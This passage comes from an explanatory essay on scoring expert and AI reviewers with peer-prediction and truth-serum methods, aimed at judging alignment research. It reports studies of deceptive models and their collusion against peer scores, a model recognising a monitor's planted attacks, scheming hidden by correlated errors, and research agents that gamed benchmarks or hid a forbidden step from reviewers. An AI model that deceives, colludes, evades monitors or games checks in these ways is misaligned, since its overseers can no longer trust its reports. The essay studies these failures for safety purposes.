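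Trout also wants most respondents to be independent experts, so that everyone expects honest answers. But few experts on AI risk are fully independent. Some work for developers or hope to. Others would gain from higher fees, because Trout recommends spending some of the money on safety research.

The annual survey could also undermine itself. The truth serum relies on people consulting their own opinion when they forecast the share of respondents who will give each answer, but people who have just seen a survey of everyone's views can forecast without doing so. If they all forecast the shares exactly, every answer gets an information score of zero, and honesty earns nothing extra. Trout would therefore ban participants from running their own surveys shortly beforehand. But the fees would roughly reveal the previous year's answers, and other researchers also publish surveys of AI experts.

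Trout calls for more tests of the truth serum, and the two later registered reports make them more urgent. A pilot could ask whether smaller incidents will happen within a year, so that the government could compare the answers with what happened.

### A small field with careers at stake

A national survey could include hundreds of people, but only ten may be qualified to review a particular technical proposal, and they probably know its author. When he wrote his post, Chan worked at the Alignment Research Center, had worked at Redwood Research and at a Berkeley alignment centre, and sat on the board of another organisation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the judges would have awarded Holden Karnofsky $15,000 in the first round of the latent-knowledge contest if he hadn't been on the centre's board.

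Reviewers who know one another can predict each other's reports without reading the proposal. If Ben has published three essays against a method, Ana already knows what he will write about a proposal that uses it. Forming her own opinion of the proposal won't help her predict his report, so a payment based on that report gives her no reason to form one. The funder could pair her with reviewers whose views she doesn't know, but the field is so small that he may run out of them.

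Reviewers' careers matter more to them than any realistic payment. Suppose Ana dislikes a proposal from a laboratory where she might apply for a job, and thinks an honest review has a 1% chance of costing her $200,000, an expected loss of $2,000. Under the subtraction rule in the 1-in-10 example, an honest "unpromising" earns her about 0.07 points more than a false "promising", so the funder would have to pay about $29,000 a point to offset that loss. If keeping her name secret cut the risk to 0.1%, about $2,900 a point would be enough.

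Keeping reviewers' names secret costs less than paying them, but colleagues may still recognise Ana's argument or style. The funder could have his staff rewrite objections before the author sees them. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw may also want credit for it, so the funder could let reviewers sign their objections after the decision.

Paying experts when their answers match would also favour the larger of two rival schools, as similarity scores do. The funder could avoid this by recruiting from only one school, but that would hide the dispute. The funder does better to recruit from both and ask the experts in each school to predict what those in the other will say.

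### A panel for forty proposals

Suppose a funder has forty proposals, eight reviewers from two rival schools, and an evaluator with four free weeks. Two reviewers from each school read each proposal, so everyone reads twenty. Before they talk to one another, each reviewer writes down:

- the probability that the evaluator would endorse the proposal after a week's work
- her own probability that it would work on a superhuman system
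- a forecast of the other three reviewers' average answer to the first question
- a forecast of a test that the funder will run within a year
- her strongest objection

The evaluator then checks four proposals chosen at random.

If a careful reading takes $500 worth of time, paying only for accuracy on the checked proposals would again require stakes that few reviewers would accept. The funder would do better to pay $500 for each reading and add a modest bonus for accurate forecasts of the checks and tests. The bonus won't make anyone read a proposal, but it gives reviewers who do read it a reason to report the probabilities they actually believe. A reviewer's written objection is the funder's best evidence that they read the proposal. The funder doesn't pay for agreement, because that could reward skimming, or for probabilities about superhuman systems, because he can't score them.

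Here are four reviews of a proposal to have one model monitor another:

| Reviewer | Evaluator will endorse it | Forecast of the others' average | Monitor will still catch 80% of attacks by next year's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15% | 55% | 40% |
| Ben | 60% | 55% | 75% |
| Chloe | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| Dev | 55% | 55% | 75% |

The proposal would win a vote by three to one. But Ana expected to be outvoted, while the others were surprised by how low the average was. Ben, for example, forecast that the other three would average 55%, and they averaged 45%. Ana understands what her colleagues think and still disagrees, so the funder should read her objection first. She may just be a pessimist, which he can check by looking at her other nineteen reports. If they average 45%, her 15% probably reflects something about this proposal, but if they average 15%, it mostly reflects her pessimism.

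Ana objects that a more capable model would recognise the planted attacks in the test. The funder shows her objection to the other reviewers without her name. Ben drops to 35% and Dev to 30%, while Chloe stays at 65%. The revisions show that Ben and Dev hadn't considered the point or had underrated it, but not that the point is right, because Ana may simply have written a persuasive paragraph. The funder keeps the original and revised numbers so he can later see whether discussion brought the reviewers closer to the evaluator's verdict.

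The funder can now pay for the test before paying for the full project. Suppose the monitor catches only 65% of the new model's attacks. Ana gave that kind of result a 60% chance and Ben gave it 25%, so it favours her forecast over his by 2.4 to 1. The result also shows that the protocol gets weaker as the monitored model improves, but it doesn't show why. The new model may have recognised the test, as Ana feared, or it may just have been better at hiding its attacks. Her objection would still stand if the monitor had caught 90%.

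There is a one-in-ten chance that the evaluator also checks the proposal. She has Ana's objection and a week to look for attacks that a capable model might use. If she finds one that works on current models, the funder has a reason to reject the protocol or ask for changes. If she finds none, the funder knows that the protocol survived a serious attempt to break it, but she isn't superhuman either. For a proposal that nobody can test yet, she would spend the week looking for counterexamples instead.

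The reviewers' unscored probabilities can still be useful. Suppose Chloe gives the protocol a 65% chance of being endorsed but only a 10% chance of working on a superhuman system. She evidently expects the evaluator to miss something or to answer an easier question, and the funder should ask her which. He can't tell from her scores whether the 10% is right.

The funder learns less from the panel about the reviewers than about the proposals. The four checks cover only about two of the proposals each reviewer judged. If Ana correctly predicts 80% of verdicts and Ben 65%, then after two checks each, Ana will have the better record only 41% of the time, they will tie 42% of the time, and Ben will be ahead 17% of the time. After ten rounds, with about twenty checks each, Ana will be ahead roughly 80% of the time. The funder would then have fair evidence that she is better at predicting this evaluator,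 but at one round a quarter, that would take two and a half years.

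## AI systems as the experts being scored

The funder in the last example needed two and a half years to compare two reviewers. An AI system can answer thousands of questions in a day, so a score that is too noisy for people may work for models. A reviewer wouldn't notice a 98-cent reward for honesty, but training a model on the score can add up such small differences over thousands of answers. The model doesn't have to understand the formula, since training reinforces whatever scored higher.

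A developer can also question models separately and wipe their memory between questions, so they can't agree on a verdict beforehand. But copies of a model can coordinate without communicating. They have the same weights (the numbers set during training), so if one copy takes a shortcut, the others will tend to take it too.

### Predicting one model's answer from another's

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt Schoenebeck and Yu's three-person method. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, the scorer, does the forecasting. For any two of the models, A and B, it works like this:

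1. The scorer sees three earlier questions with both models' answers, which give it some idea of how the two are related.
2. It then sees the new question and A's answer, and the researchers record the probability it gives to B's exact answer.
3. They repeat the procedure without any of A's answers.
4. A earns the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

$$\text{A's reward}=\ln P(\text{B's answer}\mid\text{A's answer})-\ln P(\text{B's answer})$$

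If A's answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, A earns 0.92. If it misleads the scorer and the probability falls to 10%, A loses 0.69. The exact wording of a long answer has a tiny probability, but the reward depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A's score is its average reward across all the other models, and across all the scorers if there are several.

In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to explain why better-informed people should be better at predicting what others will say. The puzzle asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls around a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, while a person who gets it wrong won't expect to hear four.

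The formula doesn't quite capture this, because with an ideal scorer, model A's answers reveal exactly as much about model B's as B's do about A's. Two honest models therefore get the same score on average, even if one knows far more. In a larger group, the highest score goes to the model whose answers reveal the most about the other models' answers.

### What the theorems promise

If all the models and scorers share a prior, and the scorers state their true probabilities, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average score, because distorting an answer can't make it more informative. Once every model is honest, training on the score gives none of them a reason to change. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will lead a dishonest group to honesty.

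Qiu and colleagues also prove a weaker result for models that don't share a prior. If the priors are drawn independently from one population and differ by a limited amount, honesty is approximately the best strategy in a large enough group. Suppose a question has four possible answers and everyone always gives each at least a 1% chance. To be 95% sure that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying, the theorem's formula calls for about 7,500 models and as many scorers. Those are worst-case numbers, but the main training experiment had only four models and one scorer. A few companies also make most of the leading models, so the models' priors are hardly independent.

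### A deceptive model regains its accuracy

The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. All had known answers, which the researchers kept out of the scoring and used only to check the results.

The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they collected answers from four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which they had told to deceive. A scorer with only 135 million parameters ranked these answers, and the researchers trained the first model to prefer high-ranked answers to low-ranked ones. It regained most of its lost accuracy. It recovered less when a model judge graded each answer from 1 to 10 instead, even when the judge was 50 times the scorer's size.

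Three of the four copies were answering honestly, so honest answers agreed with the majority. The training also brought back knowledge the model already had, which is easier than teaching it to judge something new.

In a separate comparison, Qiu and colleagues tested whether scores could be used to distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scores worked better as the size gap between the models and the scorer grew, even when the models were over 100 times the scorer's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong scorer can work out much of the answer by itself, while a weak one depends more on the other model's answer, so a lie harms the weak scorer's forecast more and lowers the deceptive model's score more.

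This pattern had exceptions. In pairings of an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions. The 81% came from a scorer larger than the models it scored.

Peer scores also did poorly at predicting whether an individual answer was correct. The table shows correlations with correctness, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

| Size of scorer or judge | Peer score | Judge's grade |
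|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain why the largest scorer favoured wrong answers. They recommend choosing a scorer by testing several on questions with known answers. The best scorer for those questions may not be the best for conceptual questions about alignment.

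The correlation between average peer scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Conceptual alignment research has some of the structure of mathematics, but its disputes look more like those in the humanities.

All the models in these experiments are old, and most are small. The largest has 405 billion parameters, but the deception tests used models with 27 billion or fewer. Nobody knows whether the results hold for the far more capable models of late 2026.

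### When half the models lie

The theorems cover the case where one model lies and the rest are honest, but not collusion. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues vary how many of four models are told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four models were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter scorer, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. With this smaller scorer, an individual model generally scored higher by being honest, whatever the others did.

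Weak scorers also did well when scoring a group of three honest and three deceptive models from different families. They did well, too, with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to lie.

These tests cover a dishonest majority but not coordinated lying, because the deceptive models had the same instructions but no way to agree on which lies to tell. Models that train together on the score could learn to give the same wrong answers. A weak scorer may be especially vulnerable to this. If two strong models, A and B, base their answers on an easily computed signal that the scorer can't detect, A's answer will greatly improve the scorer's forecast of B's.

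The slides suggest making the group large and diverse, perhaps by including people, which would make collusion harder. It would also help when only one expert is right, since a model could never be sure that it was the only one to know something. But the slides call these remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

### Scoring a written review

A funder usually wants reviewers' reasons as well as their verdicts. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, score Ana's written review by how well it helps a language model predict Ben's. They argue that text is easier to score than a single word, because a language model can already estimate how likely one review is given another. The funder doesn't need many similar proposals or any forecasts from the reviewers.

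Two reviews can also predict each other because both repeat the paper's abstract or use the same stock phrases. Lu and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite every review in a standard style. In one version, they also let it see the abstract before it makes either forecast:

$$\ln P(\text{Ben's review}\mid\text{Ana's review, abstract})-\ln P(\text{Ben's review}\mid\text{abstract})$$

Ana then earns nothing for repeating the abstract. The researchers tested this on reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score, and using the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered it more. Both drops were larger when the predictor was given the abstract. Some of the difference may reflect habits that human reviewers share, since the score measured how well each review predicted another human's review.

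The same correction could remove some low-effort signals. If the funder lets the predictor see each proposal's table of contents, reviewers gain nothing by checking whether it lists an experiment. But the funder has to think of the shortcut first, and can't remove the effect of a fashion that reviewers apply only after reading the whole proposal.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to compare how well models review papers. A GPT-4o judge gave reviews higher marks after the researchers had a model rephrase them or added the same meaningless sentences to each. The researchers' own score didn't rise significantly in either case. A model trained on the marks of a judge that rewards padding will learn to add it.

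### Labels that predict one another

Other researchers look for consistency within a single model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have a model label claims as true or false, then train it on its own labels. They start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and look for labels that are each easy to predict from the others:

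1. The algorithm gives a few claims random labels.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing ones.
3. It fixes contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both being "true".
4. It keeps the change if the whole set of labels now fits together better, and occasionally even if it doesn't.

On a test of common misconceptions, a model trained on its own labels was right 91% of the time, compared with 92% for one trained on the correct labels. When the task was to tell which of two blog posts had a male author, the method was right 80% of the time and people 60%. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet with feedback based on labels the method produced. It did about as well overall as a version that relied on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

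The method failed when the right answer depended on an idea the model didn't associate with the task. The researchers pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better, and it did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason. What the model learned in pretraining guides the method, so the method succeeds to the extent that this learning matches the source of the right answers. Pretraining data contain plenty of opinions about controlling superhuman systems, but no examples of anyone succeeding or failing to control one.

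A consistent set of labels can also track the wrong property. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several label-free methods on political statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. When prompted to identify the accurate statements, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. This is an example, in real models, of the earlier argument about two worlds with the same reports. The methods were also about as confident on value judgments, which have no agreed answer, as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues name conceptual research questions as another case where a model may not know enough to answer, and warn that the failure might go unnoticed.

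The Bayesian truth serum can also serve as a training reward. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, sample many responses from one model, each with an answer and a forecast of how the other responses will answer. After training on the truth serum score, the model gave in to a user's pressure to change its answer 4% of the time instead of 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Establishing the common prior that human panels lack takes almost no effort here, because every respondent is the same model. But the panel can then report only that model's beliefs, and the researchers acknowledge that their method targets those beliefs, not the correct answer.

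### Models that make the same mistakes

If models' errors were unrelated, agreement among a thousand of them would be strong evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research by AI systems will be more correlated than research by humans, because the systems share weights, training data and training methods.

There is good evidence that models from different companies also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one dataset and 42% in another. Both rates were roughly double what chance would produce, or higher. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may get worse as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority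 vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Confidence may not help identify shared errors. In a small sample of science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were often confident in the wrong answers they shared.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions that had resolved. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging any number of models reduces random error no more than averaging 1.3 independent ones would. The 0.77 figure exaggerates the problem, because each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two models that always forecast 50%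 would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

Bowkis and colleagues describe how shared errors could mislead a developer. An AI system writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own), and all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the developer starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the model isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. If the papers were independent, ten reassuring results would cut the probability of scheming to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and a wrong theory would make all ten papers reassuring whether or not the model is scheming, the probability falls only to about 9%. Peer scores wouldn't reveal the problem if the models doing the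 scoring also accepted the theory.

### Automated researchers with a benchmark to aim at

AI systems already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems, including deception and flattery. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small model, testing those methods on several benchmarks and building on one another's results. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

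Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The researchers don't consider the comparison fair, because the people couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Benchmarks measured whether these agents' methods worked, so the agents didn't have to persuade anyone. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the hard-to-judge tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Even so, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, while others built training data to imitate a benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. Improving the score on only one benchmark didn't produce a general improvement. A peer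 score is also a single target, and conceptual questions have no hidden benchmark to show whether a higher score means better research.

### Testing peer scores on conceptual questions

A fair test needs questions that are conceptual for the models but have answers the researchers know. To study hard-to-judge research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that a specialist can judge but a non-specialist can't, or finished research too recent to be in a model's training data. Both would work here. For example, a developer could take new arguments about alignment in which specialists have found a fatal flaw, mix them with sound ones, and see whether peer scores favour the models that can tell them apart.

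The developer should report results separately for questions that most of the models get wrong, because a score that does well only when the majority is right adds little to a majority vote. The developer should also plant a tempting but irrelevant feature, such as a mention of a famous laboratory in half of the arguments, and include some questions that specialists consider open, on which a good method shouldn't produce confident answers. The scorer should be chosen before the developer sees the results, since a scorer of the wrong size can turn a positive correlation negative.

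He should then train the models on the score and measure their accuracy during training. If scores keep rising while accuracy stays flat, the models are learning to agree on something other than the truth. Training several models together would test for collusion better than telling some of them to lie.

The test would also need more material than researchers have so far. With the 92 pairs in the TASTE answer key, a method that matches the best model's 60% has only about a 50% chance of doing significantly better than guessing. About 200 pairs would raise that chance to 80%.

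If peer scores pick out the models that recognise a flaw specialists already know about, that would justify using the scores on similar questions, with occasional checks by specialists. It would be weaker evidence about superhuman systems, where specialists may share the models' mistakes. Failure would be easier to interpret, because a funder would have little reason to rely on peer scores for undiscovered flaws if they had failed on a known one.
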